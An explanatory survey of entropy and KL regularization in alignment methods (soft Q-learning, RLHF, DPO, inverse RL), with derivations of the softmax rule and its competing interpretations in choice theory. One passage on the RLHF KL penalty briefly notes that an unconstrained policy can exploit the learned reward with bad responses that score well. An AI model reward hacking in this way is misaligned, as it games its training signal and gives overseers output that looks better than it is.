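# Entropy regularization in alignment methods and what it assumes about agents

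## The entropy term and the softmax rule it produces

Entropy regularization is the practice of adding a term that favours randomness to whatever an agent maximizes. Several methods for getting AI systems to do what people want use it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Soft Q-learning trains an agent by trial and error and rewards it for keeping its choices varied. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without first building a separate model of what people like. All four use the same formula, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with how good the choice is.

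The softmax rule follows from the entropy term by a few lines of algebra, whatever the reason for adding the term. In one method the randomness represents a person's mistakes, while in another the designer wants an agent to act randomly while it learns. Anyone who infers a person's or a model's values from the rule has to know which reason applies.

### Reward, policy, entropy and KL divergence

A reward r(a) is a number that measures how good option a is. A policy π is a rule that gives each option a probability π(a), where the options are actions or, for a language model, responses to a prompt. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)·r(a) over all options.

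An agent that maximizes only expected reward always takes the best option, even when the second-best is almost as good. People do not choose this way, and an agent that is still learning probably shouldn't either.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

With natural logarithms, a policy that picks among three options with equal probability has an entropy of log 3, about 1.10, while one that always picks the same option has an entropy of zero.

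The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one policy is from another, here a reference policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a))

The KL divergence from π to ρ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Swapping π and ρ can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an option that ρ rules out. When ρ is uniform over n options, the KL divergence equals log n − H(π), so penalizing it amounts to rewarding entropy, apart from a constant.

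### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose an agent maximizes expected reward plus α times entropy, where α is the entropy coefficient. The best policy is the softmax rule, which picks each option with probability

p(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/α)

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z. Putting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π gives

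Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) = α log Z − α KL(π‖p)

The term α log Z does not depend on π. The remaining term is never positive and is zero only when π equals p. So the softmax rule scores higher than every other policy, and its score is α log Z.

The same argument works for a penalty on divergence from a reference policy, and Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, present it in that more general form. Let β be the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β·KL(π‖ρ) is

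p(a) = ρ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

with Z again chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward tilts the reference policy instead of replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the entropy version by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier to hold the probabilities to a sum of one, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, does the same for the KL version.

Take three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0.

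| Objective | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, β = 1, reference 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

With α = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. The expected reward is 1.58 and the entropy is 0.83, for a total of 2.41. Always taking the best option would score 2 on this objective, and choosing evenly would score 2.10. Halving α squares every ratio between probabilities, so one unit of reward multiplies the odds by 2.72 when α is 1 and by 7.39 when α is 0.5. The policy approaches always taking the best option as α shrinks towards zero, and an even spread as α grows.

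In the last row, the reference policy favours the middle option over the best one by eight to one. The best option's extra unit of reward multiplies its odds against the middle option by only 2.72, so the middle option is still chosen 72% of the time. Suppose an observer sees only the probabilities and assumes an ordinary softmax rule with a temperature of 1 and no reference. That observer would conclude that the middle option is better than the best one by log 8 − 1, or about 1.08 units, when it is actually worse by 1 unit. The log 8 comes from the reference policy, and the 1 subtracted from it is the true difference in reward.

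Some training objectives contain both terms. The same calculation then gives a policy proportional to ρ(a)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(a)/(α+β)). The temperature is α+β, and the entropy bonus flattens the reference distribution. With α and β both 1, the three probabilities become 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12.

### Sequences of decisions

Most decisions lead to further decisions. Let s be the current situation, or state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount later rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state s′ that follows:

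Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

In ordinary planning the value of a state is the value of its best action. With an entropy bonus it becomes

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

This is the soft value, and the two lines together make up the soft Bellman equation. The policy is again softmax, now over Q instead of the immediate reward: π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but exactly one solution exists when the sets of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1 (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026, *TRAIL-IRL*). Repeated substitution finds it.

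The soft value of n actions is at least the value of the best action and exceeds it by at most α log n. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the excess over the average value of the actions an "option premium", the worth of being able to choose. This premium also affects earlier decisions. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to a room with one exit worth 1, and the right path to a room with two exits worth 1 each. Both paths have the same expected reward, but with α = 1 and no discounting, the right-hand room has a soft value of 1 + log 2, about 1.69, so the agent goes right two times in three.

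That is a substantive assumption if the agent is supposed to be a person. Someone who plans by expected reward and whose randomness is plain error gains nothing from a second identical exit, and would have no reason to lean right. The formula for a single choice fits both this person and one who values options, but the formula for a sequence assumes that the person values options.

### Two options: the Bradley–Terry model

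With two options the softmax rule simplifies. If τ is the choice temperature, the amount of randomness attributed to a human chooser, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/τ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to turn people's comparisons into rewards. A reward model is a network that scores responses, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. At τ = 1, A wins 50% of the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

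Zhao points out that adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change any comparison probability. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so the rewards have no natural zero. A high reward means only that a response is better than some other response to the same prompt, not that it is good.

### What behaviour cannot reveal about temperature

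Rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by 10 leaves each exponent r(a)/τ unchanged, and therefore every probability. The same holds for sequences, because Q and V grow by the same factor. Behaviour therefore determines only the ratio of reward to temperature.

Zhu and colleagues describe two migrating birds that both score flying south at 0.8 and staying put at 0.2. One almost always flies south, while the other stays more often. If their temperatures were 0.1 and 0.5, the first would fly south 99.8% of the time and the second 77% of the time. But a bird with a temperature of 0.1 and scores of 0.56 and 0.44 would also fly south 77% of the time, because it only slightly prefers to go. Observing this choice alone, however many times, therefore can't show whether a bird that flies south 77% of the time chooses erratically or is nearly indifferent.

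Researchers get around this by fixing either the temperature or the scale of the rewards by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to 1 and expresses all rewards in those units, which it describes as standard practice. Zhu and colleagues instead force every reward function to have the same overall size and estimate the temperature. Their preferred model of 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks has four kinds of reward and three levels of temperature. Those levels can be compared with one another only because of the convention. A stork whose rewards were all twice as large, with the same underlying noise, would be estimated to have half the temperature.

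Learning the temperature requires outside information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual Bradley–Terry model fixes the labeller's precision at 1, and that estimating it requires a calibration reward, which is a set of choices whose true rewards the experimenter already knows.

The same ambiguity affects training. A policy trained against the reward model with a KL penalty depends on the reward divided by the KL coefficient, β. Pitis observes that the reward scale and β therefore matter only in combination, so tuning both is redundant. Knowing that β is 0.1 doesn't tell a reader how far the policy will move unless they also know the reward model's scale. If labellers were noisier than assumed, the learned rewards are too small, and the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference than the designer intended.

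### One symbol, opposite meanings

Notation varies across the literature, and β is easy to misread because its two common uses have opposite effects. Work on human choice commonly uses β for the inverse of the temperature and calls it the "rationality coefficient". In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), β = 0 describes a person who chooses at random, and a very large β describes someone who always picks the best option. Work on language models commonly uses β for the KL coefficient, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does in deriving DPO, so a large β makes the reward count for less.

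With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 again and a uniform reference policy, a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 gives the best option more than 99.9% of the probability. If β = 0.1 is instead a rationality coefficient, the temperature is 10 and the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

Other symbols also vary between papers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses τ for the KL coefficient, as do Schulman and colleagues. From here on, each quantity has its own letter, regardless of the notation in the original papers.

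| Symbol | Name | What it describes | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | choice temperature | randomness attributed to a human chooser | choices nearer to an even spread |
| α | entropy coefficient | bonus in a learning agent's objective | policy nearer to an even spread |
| β | KL coefficient | penalty for leaving the reference policy | policy nearer to the reference |

### Five reasons for adding the term

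A good fit to the data doesn't show why the softmax rule applied, so evidence for a reason has to come from elsewhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a softmax model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it gives a perfect fit. Consider an agent with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 that takes its best option 85% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. Its choice frequencies are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Rewards of −0.11, −3.00 and −3.00 at temperature 1 match these frequencies, but they wrongly make the two worse options equally good.

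The most common explanation for τ is human error. On this view, a person has stable values but sometimes picks the worse option, though less often when more is at stake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice this way, with a single fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of human feedback. The explanation would be supported if people sometimes reversed their own choices when given the same options again, and if these reversals became rarer at the predicted rate as the options differed more in value, measured some other way.

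The randomness in the softmax rule can also represent the observer's ignorance rather than randomness in the person's behaviour. Someone who knows only a few facts about a person's behaviour may adopt the most spread-out distribution consistent with those facts, to avoid assuming anything more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the softmax rule this way, from the single requirement that the person's expected reward be satisfactory. Its derivation combines the two ideas, because the person falls short of perfect reward and the observer's caution produces the spread. If ignorance is the real reason, predictions should become less random as the observer learns more about the person, even if the person's behaviour stays the same.

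The usual reason for giving a learning agent an entropy bonus is exploration. An agent that commits early to the action that looks best may never try a better one, and a bonus weighted by α keeps it trying others. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) justifies the term this way. Evidence for this justification would be that agents with the bonus find rewards that otherwise identical agents miss, and that the bonus stops being useful once learning is over.

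A fitted temperature cannot distinguish search from error. Among the storks, Zhu and colleagues found that higher temperatures went with positions farther ahead on the migration route. They connect this with earlier studies in which the birds in front search for rising air and the followers copy them. If that is right, some of the irregularity measured by the temperature is search. The association is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, and a reader who took temperature to mean error would overlook the possibility.

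In RLHF, the penalty weighted by β is meant to keep the policy close to a trusted model. The learned reward is reliable mainly on responses similar to those people have compared, so an unconstrained policy can find bad responses that score well. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to prevent this reward hacking and preserve the model's command of language. Evidence for this rationale would be that quality, measured independently of the learned reward, falls as the policy moves away from the trusted model and stops falling when the penalty restrains it.

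The last reason is mathematical convenience. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both models' objectives, chiefly to make each objective strongly concave in the policy, meaning that it curves down on all sides from a single peak. Their convergence proof needs this property. They caution that it holds for the probabilities over outputs but does not carry over to the neural network's weights, which are what training adjusts. Convenience is the likely reason for an entropy term when a proof or training run fails without it but does just as well with another strongly concave term.

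Authors often give several of these reasons at once. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) credits entropy regularization with encouraging exploration, smoothing optimization and producing robust strategies, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same reasons. These claims may all be true of a given system, but each needs its own test. Pitis adds that neither exploration nor robustness is a reason to choose the softmax rule in particular, since other regularizers serve those purposes too.

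## Different accounts of a decision maker that give the same softmax rule

Several theories of choice lead to exactly the softmax rule. With τ = 1, for example, they all predict that a person choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 takes the better one 73% of the time. But they explain the choices differently, and therefore have different implications for how well off the person is.

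### Luce's axiom

In the 1950s the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities that involves no theory of what goes on in the chooser's mind. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it precisely. Let p(a, A) be the probability of choosing option a from menu A, and let B be a smaller menu, drawn from A, that contains a. Then

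p(a, A) = p(a, B) · p(B, A)

where p(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. When every option has a positive probability, this is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which says that the odds of a against b are the same in every menu that contains both.

Let w(a) be the odds of a against a fixed reference option c. In a menu containing a, b and c, the odds of a against b are w(a)/w(b), and by IIA they are the same in every other menu that contains a and b. So p(a, A) equals w(a) divided by the sum of w over the menu A. Since w(a) is positive, we can write it as exp(v(a)), which gives the softmax rule.

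That last step defines v as the logarithm of the odds, and nothing in the axiom connects v to how good an option is. When Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop the requirement that every option have a positive probability, the axiom describes a person who first narrows the menu to the best options, using an ordinary ranking, and then breaks ties at random with exponential weights. They suggest that the weights may reflect past experience or mental associations with no bearing on which option is better, so an observer who treated the weights as rewards would be measuring how the person breaks ties.

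### Tastes the observer cannot see

In a random utility model, the person makes no mistakes. Option a gives them r(a) + ε(a). They know both parts and choose the option with the highest total. The observer knows only r(a), so the choice looks random from outside.

The softmax rule results if the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. At scale 1, the probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The total for option b therefore falls below x with probability exp(−exp(r(b) − x)). Because the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the probability that every total falls below x is exp(−S·exp(−x)), where S = Σ exp(r(b)). The probability density for option a coming out on top with a total of exactly x is

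exp(r(a) − x) · exp(−S·exp(−x))

and integrating over x gives exp(r(a))/S. With a scale of τ instead of 1, each reward is divided by τ.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the econometric use of this model to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences. If the hidden tastes average zero, the expected total of the best option is the soft value, τ log Σ exp(r(b)/τ), so a sequence of such decisions obeys the soft Bellman equation even though the model has no entropy term.

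There is little independent reason to think tastes follow a Gumbel distribution. Pitis cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with independent and identically distributed noise and at least three options, IIA holds only if the noise is Gumbel. This is a reason to assume Gumbel noise only for someone who already accepts IIA. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but defend it because it saves computation, since normally distributed tastes give no comparable formula. Pairwise comparisons would hardly distinguish Gumbel tastes from normal ones. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, Gumbel tastes imply that they choose A over C 88.1% of the time, and normal tastes imply 89.1%.

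The hidden part of utility may vary from one occasion to the next or from person to person. If it varies only between people, each person could be perfectly consistent, and the temperature fitted to the group's choices would measure how much its members disagree.

### Attention that costs something

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, describes a person who doesn't know what the options are worth. The person starts with some beliefs and can investigate before choosing, at a cost proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of those beliefs. One reason for using this cost is that if the person investigates by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, the expected number of questions is roughly proportional to the expected fall in entropy.

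The KL-penalized formula from the previous section solves most of this problem. Let ρ(a) be how often the person picks option a, averaged over all the situations they think they might be in. With a penalty of τ per unit of information, the total penalty is τ times the average KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities in each situation and ρ. In each situation, the person therefore maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight τ, where the reference policy is their own average behaviour.

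If the person cannot distinguish the options beforehand, ρ is uniform and the rule reduces to ordinary softmax. Pitis also lists a 2013 model by Ortega and Braun, in which a chooser with limited resources is penalized for KL divergence from a starting policy. The starting policy is given in their model, whereas in Matějka and McKay's model the person's beliefs and the penalty for acquiring information determine it.

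This account predicts behavior that no random utility model can produce. Suppose option 1 pays 0 in one state of the world and 1 in the other, while option 2 always pays one half. If the first state is likely enough, the person takes option 2 without investigating and never picks option 1. Now add an option 3 that pays a large sum in the first state and loses the same sum in the second. Finding out the state is now worth the effort, and a person who learns that it is the second one takes option 1, so adding option 3 has made option 1 more popular. This cannot happen with hidden tastes, because a new option can then only draw choices away from the others.

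The exact form of the cost matters, and the evidence for this form is mixed. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) note that people in perception experiments often respond less to higher rewards than this cost predicts.

### Randomizing on purpose

A person might also choose the probabilities themselves. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who picks the policy π that maximizes

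Σ [π(a) r(a) − c(π(a))]

where c is a convex function. Setting c(π) = τ π log π makes the second part an entropy bonus, and the softmax rule follows as before.

Fudenberg and colleagues give two interpretations of c. The person may want to randomize, perhaps as a hedge because they are unsure what they like. Or accuracy may take effort, and the person accepts some mistakes rather than make the effort to prevent them. Some experiments, which a later section covers, suggest that people do sometimes randomize on purpose, but deliberate randomization would not show that c has the entropy form.

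Other functions fit a single pair of options equally well. If c is 1.08 times the square of the probability, the person again takes the better of our two options 73% of the time. The two rules give different probabilities once another option worth 0 is added. Under the softmax rule, the person takes the best option 58% of the time, and its odds against each of the others stay at 2.7 to 1. Under the quadratic cost, the person takes it 64% of the time, and the odds rise to 3.6 to 1. Among costs of this additive form, only entropy satisfies IIA.

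### Why choices cannot separate the accounts

Let W(r) be the expected total that a person with hidden tastes gets from a menu with rewards r. Raising r(a) slightly helps the person only when a is the option they take, so the rate at which W grows with r(a) is the probability of choosing a. W is also convex. Convex duality, a standard result that describes a convex function by the straight lines that touch it from below, then allows W to be written as

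W(r) = max over q of [Σ q(a) r(a) + G(q)]

where q ranges over all policies and the best q is the person's own choice probabilities. So a person who always takes the best option, given tastes that nobody else can see, behaves exactly like a person who selects a policy in order to maximize expected reward plus a bonus G. With Gumbel tastes, G is τ times entropy.

*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shows that G is the average hidden taste for the option the person ends up taking. In the example, this hidden taste averages 0.31 when the person takes the option worth 1. It averages 1.31 when they take the option worth 0, because only a strong hidden taste would lead them to it. Weighting the two averages by 73% and 27% gives 0.58, which is the entropy of the choice.

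Fosgerau and colleagues extend the result to attention. For every random utility model with additive tastes, they construct an information cost that leads to the same choice probabilities. Bloedel and colleagues caution that some of these costs assign a lower cost to a more informative investigation than to a less informative one, so a cost constructed this way need not describe how anyone gathers information.

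The duality holds for one menu at a time, and comparing choices across menus can sometimes distinguish the theories. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if c must stay the same across menus, their framework and random utility models each allow some choice rules that the other does not. Both allow the softmax rule, so even a full record of choices from every possible menu would not distinguish hidden tastes from deliberate randomizing. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) proves a related equivalence between preferences that shift with the other options on offer and a model with fixed values and a cost on probabilities. It suggests that decision times or brain recordings might distinguish the two when choices cannot.

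### How well off the chooser is

The same behaviour implies a different level of welfare under each account. If the other 27% of choices are plain errors, the person in the example gets 0.73 on average. If those choices reflect hidden tastes, the average hidden taste of 0.58 counts as well, for a total of 1.31. If paying attention takes effort and the two options looked alike beforehand, the person gets 0.73 but loses 0.11 to the effort of investigating, which leaves 0.62.

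Someone who enjoys mixing also gets 1.31, because the entropy bonus is part of what they want. If c instead represents the effort of being accurate, the value depends on which policy is treated as effortless. It is 0.62 if that policy is an even split. An observer can't determine the value from choices alone, because adding a constant to c doesn't change any decision.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to help the person. The table shows average welfare in the original situation, when a helper gives the person the better option, and when the helper instead adds a third option worth 0. In the row for costly attention, the person cannot tell beforehand which option is better.

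| Account | Chooses between 1 and 0 | Receives the better option | Chooses among 1, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hidden tastes | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| Costly attention | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Taste for mixing | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.55 |

Handing over the better option leaves the person who makes errors better off by 0.27 and the person for whom attention takes effort better off by 0.38. It leaves the person with hidden tastes worse off by 0.31, because they sometimes had a good reason to choose the other option. Adding an option has the opposite effect in each case. A helper who fits a softmax model learns the values 1 and 0 but not which row applies.

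Rawat and Rust point out that economics and inverse reinforcement learning use the same equations but interpret the entropy term differently. In economics, they write, the person follows a definite best plan, and the entropy term is the expected value of rewards that the person sees but the researcher does not. They say inverse reinforcement learning uses entropy to build in a direct preference for mixed strategies. They add that, from an economist's standpoint, "it is not clear why individuals should care about the entropy" of their own policy.

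Their description does not fit all of machine learning, because some researchers add entropy to represent the observer's ignorance, following Edwin Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle (discussed in the next section). But the objection is a good one wherever entropy enters a model of what a person wants. In the previous section's example, an agent went right two times in three because the right-hand room had two exits. Hidden tastes could justify that if the exits differed in ways the agent cared about but the observer could not see. If the exits were alike in every respect, the agent's taste for each would be the same, and the second exit would give it no more reason to go right.

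### Deriving the entropy bonus from axioms

Pitis asks, from the designer's side, which rule an agent that chooses at random ought to follow. Pitis applies ordinary expected utility to chance events in the environment and a different set of axioms to the agent's own choices. Two of these axioms, both mild, require that better actions get a higher probability and that improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

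The Policy IIA axiom requires the odds of one action against another to depend only on the difference between their values. For any three actions a, b and c, the odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, and the difference in value between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so the policy must be softmax. The exponential form is a stronger claim here than in Luce's theorem, because expected utility has already fixed the scale on which the values are measured.

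The argument from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires at least three actions. With only two, any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies IIA. Pitis points out that the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF have only two options, so IIA gives no particular reason to use the Bradley–Terry formula for them.

A softmax policy does not yet imply an entropy bonus. For that Pitis adds Value IIA, which says that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Together with the other axioms, this fixes the loss from removing an action chosen with probability p at

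−α log(1 − p)

where α is the entropy coefficient. Building up a menu one action at a time then gives the soft value. In the example with α = 1, removing the action worth 0, which has a probability of 27%, costs 0.31 and takes the menu from 1.31 to 1. Removing the action worth 1 costs 1.31 and leaves 0.

Pitis calls Value IIA "a strong assumption" on which much of the theorem depends. It fails for an agent whose choices are random only because it makes errors. If all actions are equally good, such an agent loses no value when one is removed, whether it had two actions or ten. But it chooses each action with probability one half in the first case and one tenth in the second, so the value lost by removing an action cannot determine the probability of choosing it.

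Pitis shows that, given the other axioms, Value IIA is equivalent to requiring that a small improvement to an action raise the menu's value in proportion to how often the agent chooses that action. Plain error violates this condition too, and improving an action can even lower the menu's value. Suppose a softmax chooser has τ = 1 and options worth 3 and 0. Raising the worse option from 0 to 0.1 lowers the chooser's average reward by about 0.009, because the chooser picks that option more often and loses more from this than it gains from the improvement.

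Costly attention also fails the test. When the options look alike beforehand, the value of a menu is τ times the log of the average exponential rather than the summed exponential, so removing one of several equally good options again doesn't lower the value. Pitis notes that an averaged value like this violates Value IIA even though the policy is softmax.

So the axiom holds for agents that gain something from having options, and the theorem shows what follows for them. Pitis acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice has value and does not explain why. It is useful to a designer who wants an agent to keep its options open, but it is not evidence that people value menus this way. Value IIA is awkward even for a designer, because if an agent chooses each of two equally good actions half the time, removing one lowers the menu's value by 0.69 at α = 1, whether the two are different careers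 or two copies of the same train ticket.

### Near-duplicate options

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to IIA in 1960. In Matějka and McKay's retelling, a traveller is indifferent between a train and a bus and takes each half the time. A second bus is then added, identical to the first except for its colour. Under IIA each of the three options gets a third, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. One would expect the train to keep its half and the two buses to split the rest.

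Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the distinct response 9%. Adding more paraphrases would lower the distinct response's share further, even though its quality would be the same.

A KL penalty has a different effect here. If a reference policy gives half its probability to the ten paraphrases together and half to the distinct response, and all the rewards are equal, a KL-penalized policy keeps that split. The probability of each idea then depends on how much the reference gives it, and the number of wordings has no separate effect.

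The accounts of human choice also make different predictions about duplicate options. The account with Gumbel tastes gives duplicates too much probability because it assumes that tastes for each option are drawn independently, whereas a traveller who feels like taking a bus today will like both buses. A person with an entropy bonus gives equally good options equal probabilities even if two of them are the same. But Matějka and McKay prove that a person who gives up some utility to learn about the options, and who knows beforehand that two of them are duplicates, treats those two as one. If the train and the buses are equally good, the train therefore keeps its probability of one half. People's choices when they know that two options are duplicates can thus provide evidence about which account is right, which their choices among unrelated options often can't.

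Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences over text must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has others that say virtually the same thing. They tested how this affects a reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. If a large majority of annotators prefer the GPT-4 answers, a reward model trained on pairs correctly scores those answers higher. But when each query contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, standard training produced a model that scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

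Suppose 70% of annotators like detailed answers, 30% like short ones, and each picks at random among answers of the kind they like. Given one detailed and one short answer, they choose the detailed one 70% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher by log(70/30), or 0.85. Given three detailed answers and one short one, they choose each detailed answer 23% of the time and the short one 30% of the time. The softmax rule fits these rates only if the short answer scores higher, by 0.25. With these four answers, the ranking reverses whenever the majority who like detailed answers is smaller than 75%.

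Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the most common procedure, which fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then trains a policy against it, but they find that two other training algorithms, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, go wrong even with ordinary pairwise data. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about changes that look harmless, such as asking annotators to pick from a longer list to get more information from each query.

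The usual remedy is nested logit, which McFadden introduced in 1978. It sorts options into groups, called nests, and applies the softmax rule twice. Within a nest, the person chooses by a softmax with temperature τ₁. The person chooses among nests by a softmax with temperature τ₂, treating each nest as one option worth its soft value at τ₁. If the temperatures are equal, this is the ordinary softmax rule. If τ₁ is smaller, similar options mostly take probability from one another.

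If the ten paraphrases are in one nest and the distinct response is in another, the paraphrases get 91% of the probability when the temperatures are equal, 76% when τ₁ is half of τ₂, and 56% when τ₁ is a tenth of τ₂. As τ₁ approaches zero, their share approaches one half, which is the share they should have according to Debreu's argument.

The theories that produced the original rule also cover nested logit. In the random utility version, a person's hidden tastes for options in the same nest share a common part. Fosgerau and colleagues show that nested logit corresponds to a generalized entropy in which the probability of one option affects the term for another. Bloedel and colleagues connect it with a person who first learns which group of similar states the true one belongs to and then investigates within that group. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer,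 2014) takes a related approach, defining random preferences over the attributes of options instead of the options themselves.

It is hard to decide which language responses belong in the same nest, because two answers may be paraphrases to one reader and differ in an important detail to another. Each nest also needs a temperature, which cannot be inferred from comparisons between unrelated answers. Pitis describes RLHF with nested preferences as an open direction and knows of no existing work on it.

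## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the actions, whereas a theory of choice predicts behaviour from rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines goals that nobody knew how to write down. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning followed in 2008 and became the most popular version. Its softmax rule came from an argument about what the observer doesn't know, though many researchers now describe the method as a model of imperfect people.

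### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that if we assume the demonstrator always acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains anything they do, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

Less trivial rewards can also fit the observed behavior. For example, if a driver cares only about time, adding a bonus for entering each district and an equal penalty for leaving it doesn't change how the driver behaves, because over a whole trip the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the trip starts and ends. More generally, for any function Φ of the state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy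 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it doesn't change a softmax policy either.

Counting free numbers leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function has 30, but a policy has only 20 because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. For example, the reward from the first section that equals the log of each action's frequency reproduces a driver's habits perfectly, but may be useless for predicting the driver's route once a road closes.

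Researchers usually narrow the search by describing each path ζ with a short list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(ζ), with unknown weights θ. Pieter Abbeel and Ng observed in 2004 that an imitator can then do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the weights. Expected reward is the weights times the average features, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's average features also matches its expected reward, whatever the weights are.

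Different patterns of behavior can produce the same averages. Suppose three equally long routes lead to a station, with zero, one and two left turns, and a driver averages half a left turn per trip. The driver might split trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first 75% of the time and the third 25% of the time. Infinitely many other mixtures of the three routes give the same average.

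### From matched averages to the exponential

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues chose among distributions using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes stated in 1957. The principle is to use the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what you know, because any other would assume something you don't know.

The method looks for a distribution P over paths that maximizes entropy while its average features equal the observed average, f̃. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price to each feature and maximize

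H(P) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃)

Since f̃ is a constant, this is entropy plus expected reward, with a reward of θ·f(ζ) for path ζ and an entropy coefficient of 1. The algebra from the first section then gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities.

The weights in this derivation are Lagrange multipliers that make the averages match, and they are interpreted as a reward only afterwards. The derivation neither assumes nor shows that the driver maximizes anything. Gleave and Toyer call the reward interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations resemble those of ordinary planning.

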